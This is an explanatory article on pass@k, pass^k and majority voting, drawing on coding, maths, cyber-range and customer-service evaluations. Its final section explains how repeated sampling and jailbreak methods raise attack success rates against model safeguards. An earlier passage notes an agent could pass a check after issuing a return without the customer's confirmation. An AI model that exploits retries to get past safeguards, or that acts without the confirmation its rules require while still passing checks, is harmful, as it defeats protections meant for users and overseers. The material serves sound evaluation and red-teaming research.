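# Choosing between pass@k, pass^k and majority voting: which repeated-sampling metric answers which question

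## What do pass@k, pass^k and majority voting each measure?

An AI system given the same task several times may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Pass@k, pass^k and majority voting are three ways to score those attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Majority voting takes the most frequent final answer among the k attempts as the system's answer, even if fewer than half of the attempts gave it, and the score is how often that answer is right. Evaluators use these metrics on systems that write code, solve mathematical problems and handle customer requests, and safety researchers use similar metrics to measure how often a system complies with harmful requests.

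The scores can differ widely. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested a coding system that solved an average of 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt. Over the same runs, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%.

### Why the same system succeeds and then fails

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so two runs on the same input should in theory produce the same output.

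Repeated runs of a model can give different results even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results), on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They ran every combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 made the scores no steadier. When two tokens are almost equally likely, floating-point rounding or the way a server groups requests into batches can be enough to change which one the model picks.

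One changed token can change the rest of a run because the model generates each token from all the text before it. On a task from the Django web framework, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that searched a single file put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the run that searched the whole directory fixed the bug.

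### Attempts, success rates and verifiers

An attempt is one complete, independent run of a system on a task, which many papers call a trial or a sample. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that an attempt at a given task succeeds. It depends on both the task and the system, including the system's settings. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature of the coding model DeepSWE-preview from 1.0 to 0 in one scaffold, its average success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

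The per-attempt success rate, p, also differs greatly between tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 short programming problems, and the three problems they show as examples have success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The examples that follow use an imaginary benchmark with a similar spread, made up of four tasks with p = 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02. Its pass@1, which is the per-attempt success rate averaged over the tasks, is 47%.

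Judging whether an attempt succeeded requires a verifier, which is anything that tells a right output from a wrong one, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A verifier that never errs is called an oracle. Real verifiers pass some wrong outputs and fail some right ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated retail and airline customers by comparing the shop's or airline's database at the end of each conversation with the correct final state. The paper points out that an agent could pass this check after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's rules forbid. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task on which Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, even though its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

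The last term is the estimand, the quantity that a measured score is meant to estimate. Evaluators can easily leave it unstated. An evaluator with 115 retail tasks might want the success rate on those 115, or the rate on all the requests a shop will ever receive. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that extra attempts can estimate the rate on the fixed set to any desired precision, but don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from untested tasks. Pass@k and pass^k are also separate estimands. With k = 10, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts and pass^k is the chance that all ten succeed, so collecting more data on one system will not make them converge.

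### The formulas for one task

If the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one success is everything else:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All k attempts succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

At k = 1 both are just p. On the 0.60 task with k = 10, pass@10 is 99.99% and pass^10 is 0.6%.

Majority voting has no such formula. The vote on the 0.30 task can be right or wrong depending on whether the wrong attempts agree with one another, which p does not measure. Voting also requires final answers that can be matched, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so ten different programs that do the same job would get one vote each.

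Chen and colleagues gave pass@k its present form. They took from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues the rule that a problem counts as solved if any of k samples is correct, and introduced a less noisy estimator for it. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure reliability alongside pass@k, which they describe as measuring the discovery of solutions.

Nobody knows p, so an evaluator has to estimate both metrics from a record. Suppose the evaluator runs n attempts on a task, with n at least as large as k, and c of them succeed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimators, both of which Yao and colleagues give, are:

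pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both estimates are calculated from every possible group of k attempts in the record. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. For example, if the 0.60 task gets ten attempts, six succeed, and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups. Four of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%.

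These estimators are unbiased, which means that they average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Putting the observed rate c/n straight into the formula for a single task gives a biased estimate. Schmid's explanatory article *Pass@k vs Pass^k* uses this shortcut, giving pass^k as (c/n)^k. With six successes in ten, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 21.6%, which is exactly right for a task with p = 0.60. But another ten attempts might bring four successes or eight, and after cubing, the overestimate from eight is larger than the underestimate from four. Over many sets of ten attempts, the shortcut averages 25.9% for pass^3, against a true 21.6%, and 90.7% for pass@3, against a true 93.6%. Chen and colleagues warn about the pass@k version and explain that the bias arises because the shortcut amounts to drawing k attempts from the record with replacement, so the same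 attempt can be drawn more than once.

### Why a benchmark's average is not enough

The benchmark score is the average of the per-task values. For the four tasks and k = 10 it works out like this:

| Per-attempt success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 59.9% |
| 0.60 | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 0.30 | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.02 | 18.3% | practically 0 |
| Average: 47% | 79% | 15% |

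Someone who has only the 47% and puts it into the formulas would get a pass@10 of 99.8% and a pass^10 of 0.05%, both of which are badly wrong.

Calculating from the average amounts to assuming that all four tasks have a 47% success rate. Ten attempts at such a task would nearly always include at least one success, but would almost never all succeed. On the actual benchmark, all ten attempts at the 0.02 task usually fail, and the 0.95 task can't offset this in the average because its pass@10 is already at its maximum. All ten attempts at the 0.95 task succeed more often than not.

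Jensen's inequality gives the general result. The average of a curve's values is at most the curve's value at the average if the curve bends downwards, and at least that value if it bends upwards. For p between 0 and 1, 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards and p^k bends upwards. The true pass@k is therefore at or below the figure computed from the average p, and the true pass^k is at or above its corresponding figure. Since pass@k is never below pass@1 and pass^k is never above it, differences in p between tasks pull both towards pass@1. In the extreme case, a system that always solves 47 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 53 has a pass@k and a pass^k of 47% at every k.

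The effect in real data is large. This table sets two of the systems that Bjarnason and colleagues measured beside what their averages would have implied:

| System | pass@1 | pass@5, measured | pass@5, from the average | pass^5, measured | pass^5, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

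Likewise, the GPT-4o agent that Yao and colleagues tested on retail tasks had a pass@1 of 61.2% and a pass^8 a little under 25%. If the agent had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, independently on each try, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. The drop to 25% is steep, but it is a weaker sign of inconsistency than people take it to be.

Explanatory examples make it easy to treat a benchmark's average success rate as if it were every task's rate. Anthropic says that each task has its own success rate, but illustrates both metrics with a single rate of 75%. At that rate, the chance of three successes in a row is 42%, and by k = 10 pass@k is near 100% and pass^k is near zero. These figures are roughly right for one task or a set of equally hard tasks, but a benchmark whose *average* is 75% could have a pass^10 anywhere from 6% to 75%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute the metric for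 each task before averaging.

(Confusingly, this error runs in the opposite direction to the small-sample shortcut described earlier. Luck in short records adds differences between tasks that do not exist, which inflates pass^k. Pooling the tasks removes differences that do exist, which deflates it.)

Differences in success rate between tasks also change how pass@k grows. On any one task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, but the shortfall across the whole benchmark fell only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. They measured the shortfall as the negative logarithm of pass@k, which almost equals 1 − pass@k when pass@k is high. They proved that, for large k, a power law with exponent b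 appears when the density of tasks with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0 and, under mild conditions, only then. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average chance that all k attempts fail is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% of tasks unsolved on average, compared with 0.1% if every task had a 50% success rate.

At large k, the unsolved tasks are therefore mostly the hardest ones. In the four-task benchmark, the task with a 0.02 success rate per attempt accounts for 97% of the gap between pass@10 and 100%, and raising that task's pass@k to 95% would take 149 attempts. Almost all of pass^10 comes from the task with a 0.95 success rate.

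So a change to a system can affect one metric without affecting the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further reinforcement learning, on about 500 tasks from five business settings. Pass@1 rose in every setting, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. By k = 5 the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and by k = 20 it had almost vanished, while pass^k improved more noticeably. They interpret this to mean that training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve but enabled it to solve few new ones. The figures fit that interpretation, though the model got worse at some individual tasks.

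### Picking one output from k attempts

Majority voting is one of many methods that run k attempts and return one of the outputs. Others pick an output at random, pick the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, or use a second model to choose. All of these methods score at least pass^k and at most pass@k.

The pick is always right when all k attempts in a batch are right, never right when all are wrong, and may be right or wrong when the batch is mixed. On each task, the probability that the pick is right therefore lies between the probability that all k attempts succeed and the probability that at least one does. Averaging over tasks keeps this order. The result holds even if the attempts are not independent, as long as all three scores use the same batches and the same verifier.

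A method's accuracy is guaranteed to fall between pass^k and pass@k only if it always returns one of the k outputs. A model that reads ten drafts and writes an eleventh can be right when all ten are wrong, so it can score above pass@k. A method that sometimes declines to answer can score below pass^k.

For the four tasks, then, a majority vote over ten attempts scores somewhere between 15% and 79%. Picking at random scores 47%, the same as a single attempt. The proof doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated way of choosing does better than random. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. A single attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, choosing the one with the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests solved 77.5%. The last figure is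 pass@100, which they describe as the result of an oracle choosing. With Codex, they found that ranking attempts by the *sum* of the log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random.

On those problems, being able to recognise a right answer raises the score from 44.5% to 77.5%. The lowest possible score comes from choosing a wrong output whenever there is one. Somebody who needs all k outputs to be right gets that same score, because a single wrong output spoils the result.

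### Three facts about the use

Which score matters depends on who chooses among the outputs, whether they can recognise a right one, and what a failed attempt costs.

A programmer with a good test suite can run ten attempts and keep whichever passes, so pass@10 measures their chance of success. Chen and colleagues contrast this with autocomplete, where there are no tests and the tool should show only one suggestion to avoid overwhelming the user. That suggestion has to be chosen without checking whether it works, so the success rate can fall anywhere between pass^k and pass@k. In customer service, there may be no chance to choose among attempts. Each conversation changes a real order and the shop has to accept every result, which is why Yao and colleagues wanted a metric that counts a task as a success only if every attempt succeeds.

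Writers on the subject seem to disagree about whether human review makes failures more acceptable. Brooker (2026) thinks pass@k is mostly the wrong measure for agents and accepts it only where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, on agent reliability, hold that moderate reliability may suffice when humans review the output, as with coding assistants, but that a system acting alone cannot be allowed to fail unpredictably 10% of the time. These views are compatible because a reviewer can catch errors, which makes failures less dangerous, but also has to sit through every failure. Brooker says that someone who gets one good result in ten tries concludes that the product is junk. An automatic checker catches errors without making a person sit through them, but retries still use time and computing, which Milletarì and Kundu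 count as a reason against relying on them for long tasks.

Some failures also make a retry impossible. In the retail half of τ-bench, a customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange a couple of items, but the GPT-4o agent submitted the exchange with only the first. A second attempt could not have helped that customer, even if the agent's pass@2 was high.

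## Can the system do the task at all?

Some questions about an AI system can be answered by a single success. A government may want to know whether any model can take over a company's network by itself, or a mathematician may want to know whether a model can settle a famous open problem. The answer is yes even if only one attempt in ten succeeds. Pass@k suits these questions, provided somebody can recognise the successful attempt.

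### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The attack ends in control of the whole network, so a finished attempt is easy to recognise. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

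Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, 35 contain only failures and one contains only successes, so the estimate of pass@3 is 71% and the estimate of pass^3 is 0.8%. Pass@3 is the relevant metric for whether the model can carry out the attack at all, although a single finished attempt is enough to show that it can. AISI concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody has given it access, and one finished attempt in ten would have supported the same conclusion.

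In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. Its pass@3 was 97%, up by about a third, and its pass^3 was 17%, a twentyfold increase. Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate really doubled, because two versions with the same success rate, about halfway between the two observed rates, would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of progress because the April version could not complete it and the later checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts.

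Pass@k treats all failures alike, so it hides partial progress when no attempt succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, so its pass@10 was zero, the same as for a model that gets stuck on the first step. But it completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. An evaluator who looked only at finished attempts would not have seen that models were getting close.

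A success also settles only the question that the evaluator actually set. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models in its title had solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts were 11 of 11 and 12 of 12, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, who also reports that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The runs therefore answer a somewhat easier question than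 the one AISI meant to ask. (On records like these, with no failures at all, the estimates of pass@k and pass^k are both 100%, and it makes no difference which one an evaluator reports.)

### Open problems in mathematics

The second case comes from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the four other models tested solved none.

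Open problems have no answer key, so recognising a success takes care. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a checker that accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement that was set, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a complete recheck by the core of Lean. They compare this with First Proof, a project in which thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions by hand, with two or three referees on each. A proof checker can grade a hundred attempts per problem, which would be impractical for human referees.

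Because the check is strict, a model's score on this benchmark can be well below its ability to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof ran to 18 pages. Formalising the result later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

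Since each model had one attempt per problem, the official 3% is an estimate of pass@1, and no pass@k for larger k can be calculated from it. Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra outside the benchmark's rules. Across all attempts, including the official ones, the model solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
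| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI warns against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark score, because the budgets were larger, the agent's setup varied, and some problems got more attempts than others. For the same reasons, the rise from 3% to 7% should not be read as pass@1 growing to pass@k. The first two problems in the table are the ones from the official run, and the model solved them every time. Every solution to the other three cost more than the official limit of $300, so none would have counted in the benchmark. More attempts at $300 each might have found cheaper solutions, but there is no evidence of that in the record. The larger budget per attempt may well have mattered more than the number of attempts.

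Solving those five problems took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official run. The model failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. Most of those problems had between two and five attempts, too few to rule out bad luck. If the model had a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time. So this model could solve at least five of the problems. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by late October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

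Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about how AI results in mathematics are usually publicized: "Successes are announced and failures are not." This does little harm if the question is whether a system can solve a problem at all, because a checked proof is valid however many attempts it took. But without the number of failures, readers can't estimate p, and so can't estimate pass@k for any particular k. A mathematician with a different problem and a limited budget can't tell from the announcement whether the model is worth trying.

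### What pass@k puts a ceiling on

Pass@k is an upper bound on the score of any method that picks one of k outputs. If 64 attempts at a task all fail, no way of choosing among them can help. People sometimes treat pass@k as an upper bound on what a system is capable of, which is right only in this narrow sense. The bound applies to independent attempts by the system as tested, with those prompts, tools and budgets, and does not limit what the same model could do under better conditions.

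An experiment by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, shows the difference clearly. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 "bridge questions", which need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They varied both the number of attempts (k) and the number of searches allowed in each attempt (T), and named the resulting metric PASS@(k,T).

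With no searches, 64 attempts solved only 3 of the 100 questions. With one search, a single attempt succeeded 31% of the time, and 64 attempts solved 67 questions. With up to five searches, 64 attempts solved 77. An evaluator who tested the model without a search tool and took its pass@64 of 3% as the limit of its ability would have underestimated it by a factor of about 25, and more attempts would have done very little to correct the error.

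Larger token budgets can have a similar effect. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its suite of shorter cyber tasks to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that AISI estimates would take a human over eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI expects that the models in its network simulations would also improve with budgets above 100 million tokens.

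Feedback between attempts can also get a system past the ceiling. The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent, so the tenth attempt starts with no knowledge of how the first nine failed. A programmer who pastes the error message into the next prompt breaks that assumption and usually gets a better result. In FrontierMath Erdős, much of this feedback comes within a single attempt, because the agent has up to 72 hours to write a proof, check it with Lean and revise it. If Epoch AI had counted every revision as a new attempt, the same work would have had a much larger k.

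Evaluators rarely know how much better a system could have done with better elicitation, the effort to bring out its best performance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged the models might have done better on Zero Energy with more money to spend, improved scaffolding or a person directing them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI regards its figures as minimum capabilities. How many of these extra resources a real attacker could have is a separate question.

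Further training can also move the ceiling, and outsiders may not notice. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the later one could finish Cooling Tower. AISI points out that capability can jump like this without a new model release.

### How extra attempts inflate the score

Pass@k can also overstate a system's ability. Suppose a benchmark has multiple-choice questions with four options, and a program that can't read the questions picks an option at random each time. The chance that ten guesses all miss the right option is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%, so the program's pass@10 is about 94%.

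At that point pass@k can even rank systems backwards. If a model knows the answers to half of the questions and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the others, its pass@10 is 50%, far below the random guesser's. Comparing a model with random guessing at the same k exposes this, but it is better to use tasks where a lucky guess is practically impossible. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, requires a proof, so a model gets no credit for just guessing whether a conjecture is true. If the verdict alone were enough, a model could always succeed in two attempts by answering "yes" once and "no" once.

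Zhai and colleagues' data seem to contain a milder case. Besides the bridge questions, they used 100 questions that compare two things and usually have only two plausible answers. One version of their model, trained to imitate example searches, answered 27% of these correctly on a single attempt without searching. Over 64 attempts, it got 67 of the 100 right at least once. Some of those answers may have come from memory, but the 67 is weak evidence of whether the model could do the research.

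A faulty grader also inflates pass@k, because each attempt gives it another chance to accept a bad output. If it accepts 2% of them, and its mistakes are independent, a system that never succeeds will have a measured pass@10 of 18% and a pass@100 of 87%.

Evaluators can also miscount attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark code that puts the number of unit tests into the formula where the number of attempts belongs. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed, since a correct program passes them all, but with n = 10 and c = 4 the formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. The paper calls this current practice, but its evidence for the effect on scores comes mostly from synthetic data, so it's hard to know how common the mistake is.

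Even with perfect grading and accurate counting, almost any model will solve almost any task that has a solution if k is large enough. Unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, every text within the length limit has some chance of being generated, including a correct solution if one fits. If a correct solution appears on average once in a million attempts, three million attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. The question "Can the system do the task at all?" therefore has a useful answer only for a stated number of attempts.

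### When every attempt fails

In practice, evaluators stop long before a million attempts, and some tasks end with no successes. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model has zero successes in 100 attempts, the task is most often broken, and the evaluator should check its wording and grader. One example comes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that an agent performs on a computer. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one specific place. An agent could then write a correct script on every attempt and still fail all 100. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes, which proves that success is possible.

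This is good advice for its intended readers, who are mostly building tests of ordinary work that they expect an agent to manage, but it doesn't apply to research problems. Nobody can write a reference solution to an open conjecture, and everyone expects repeated failures on a benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős. Some research problems may have no solution at all. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark, asks for mathematical objects that a program can check, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that its makers estimate 10–40% of its problems to be unsolvable. In July 2026 the benchmark's makers removed two problems because the checking programs were not good enough at detecting correct solutions.

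The Erdős benchmark avoids most of this by accepting a disproof as well as a proof, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. A conjecture that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute would remain impossible. Zero successes can thus come from a broken test, an impossible task, a weak setup or a model that isn't good enough, and more attempts won't tell the evaluator which. (How low a success rate a run of failures can rule out is a matter of statistics, and depends on how long the run is.)

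### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers have used pass@k at large k to study what training does to a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Pass@1 usually rises, which could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it more consistently solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Comparing the model before and after training over many attempts seems like a way to find out. If the original model eventually solves every problem that the trained one does, the training only improved consistency.

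Yue and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k for models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Zhai and colleagues, the study found that the two pass@k curves converge at large k on mathematical problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already reach, without making new ones reachable.

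One objection is that a mathematics benchmark grading only the final answer also accepts a right answer from wrong reasoning, and the chance of getting at least one such answer grows with the number of attempts. These lucky answers help most on problems that a model can't really solve, so they could make an untrained model look more capable at large k than it is.

Zhai and colleagues found a different pattern in agents that use tools. They trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 200 search questions, then gave the trained and untrained versions 64 attempts at each of the 100 bridge questions, with up to five searches per attempt:

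| k | Untrained model, pass@k | After reinforcement learning, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 81% |

As k increases, the trained agent starts slightly behind and finishes ahead, whereas a gain in consistency would produce the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do when a task requires building one search on the result of another. On 100 mathematical problems without tools, which the training hadn't covered, both versions solved 84.

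The evidence for this conclusion is weak, however. The four-point gap at k = 64 comes from five questions that only the trained agent solved and one that only the untrained agent solved. If either agent had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these six questions, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. On the mathematical problems, where the training had no overall effect, each agent still solved three problems that the other did not. The trained agent's own score on the bridge questions went from 80 to 78 to 81 as the limit on searches rose from two to three to five, so differences of two or three questions seem to be noise.

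There is firmer support for a narrower finding, that reinforcement learning worked better than training by imitation. Zhai and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions. It solved only 73 bridge questions, fewer than the untrained model. Of the ten questions that only one of the two trained versions solved, the reinforcement learning version solved nine. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches, against 40 for the untrained model and 45 after reinforcement learning.

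That difference in variety raises a further doubt about the main result. If the agent trained by reinforcement learning did better at k = 64 partly because its attempts were more varied, running the untrained model at a higher temperature might have produced some of the same gain. Zhai and colleagues tested only one small model at one temperature, and they list varying the temperature among the most important next experiments.

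Milletarì and Kundu's results show that using tools isn't enough to produce a widening gap. Their Qwen model also worked as an agent, but its advantage from reinforcement learning had almost vanished by k = 20. The two studies may not conflict, because at k = 16 the gap in Zhai and colleagues' data was only 1.5 points. If they had stopped there, they would probably have reported that the curves roughly coincided.

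Their strongest claim is that the newly solved questions lay outside the untrained agent's reach "at any sampling budget". Sixty-four attempts are too few to show that, because an agent with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 64 more than half the time. Their own analysis of how the training worked is also evidence against the claim. On all five questions that only the trained agent solved, the untrained one had found the right first page but failed to use it properly. They describe the training as a "reweighting" of strategies the untrained model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues concluded about mathematics.

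So the disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. Suppose that training raises the success rate on some task from one in ten thousand to one in ten. A user who can run 64 attempts would see the chance of at least one success rise from under 1% to 99.9%, and it would be odd to tell them that the model had gained no new ability. But the untrained model could already do the task for a user who has a proof checker and can run a hundred thousand attempts.

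## What could a persistent attacker obtain?

A chatbot user who wants help with something harmful can ask again after a refusal, and may need only one useful answer. For this attacker, much as for the programmer with a good test suite, nine failures matter little if the tenth attempt works. The matching score is the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves at least once in k attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues note in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) that this is pass@k with harmful goals as the tasks.

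The verifier in these tests is usually called a judge, and it is often another language model. It checks whether an answer gives the attacker what they asked for.

### A safeguard has to hold every time

In any batch of k attempts, either the attacker succeeds at least once or the safeguard holds throughout. So for any goal, or for the average over many goals:

chance that the safeguard holds on all k attempts = 1 − ASR@k

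The left-hand side is pass^k, with "success" now meaning that the safeguard held. A developer who wants a safeguard to withstand repeated attempts needs it to hold every time, because an attacker has to get past it only once. The identity doesn't require the attempts to be independent, since either the safeguard holds on all of them or it fails on at least one.

If the attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. For the safeguard to have a 99% chance of withstanding 100 attempts, the attacker's success rate per attempt has to be about 0.01%. Even that may be too high for a developer facing many attackers. If a thousand people each make 100 independent attempts at that rate, about ten will succeed.

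These figures apply to a single goal, or to goals that are all equally hard. As with pass@k, ASR@1 alone does not determine ASR@100 when goals vary in difficulty.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Many studies report an "attack success rate" without making clear how many attempts it allows. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examine what goes wrong when readers compare such figures. They treat each attack success rate as an estimate and argue that a threat model determines its estimand, the quantity being estimated. In general, a threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, and the attempts, money and knowledge available to them. Their formal version specifies a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

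What an attack success rate measures also depends on how the evaluator combines several attempts at one goal. Published figures usually give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. An evaluator can raise that share by allowing more attempts per goal, without changing the model or the attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two rates. The estimands must be worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its own estimand. In their medical example, a researcher fails the first condition by comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. A large trial with narrow error bars would not fix this problem.

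Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which tested two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, or getting it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The new method scored 0.89 and the existing one 0.31. But for the new method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 answers to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if the judge accepted that answer. For the existing method, they generated only one answer per request. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%, so the new method could have scored much higher even if each of its answers was less likely to succeed.

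The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test. The existing method tries 500 versions of its prompt before choosing one, so an evaluator could generate answers to 392 of those versions and count a request as successful if any answer succeeded.

They also tested Huang and colleagues' claim that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 49 answers under each of 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed at around 0.2 under nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts was much higher under the settings that made the output more random.

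This can happen because, at the same average success rate, an attacker who keeps retrying achieves more goals when the successes are spread over many requests than when they are concentrated in a few. More random sampling spread them out. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which over 49 attempts adds up to a large chance of at least one success.

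### Asking the same thing again

If repeated attempts help this much, an attacker might do well without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this against a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That study allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but gave the baseline, the original request with no jailbreak, only one. The baseline's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31.

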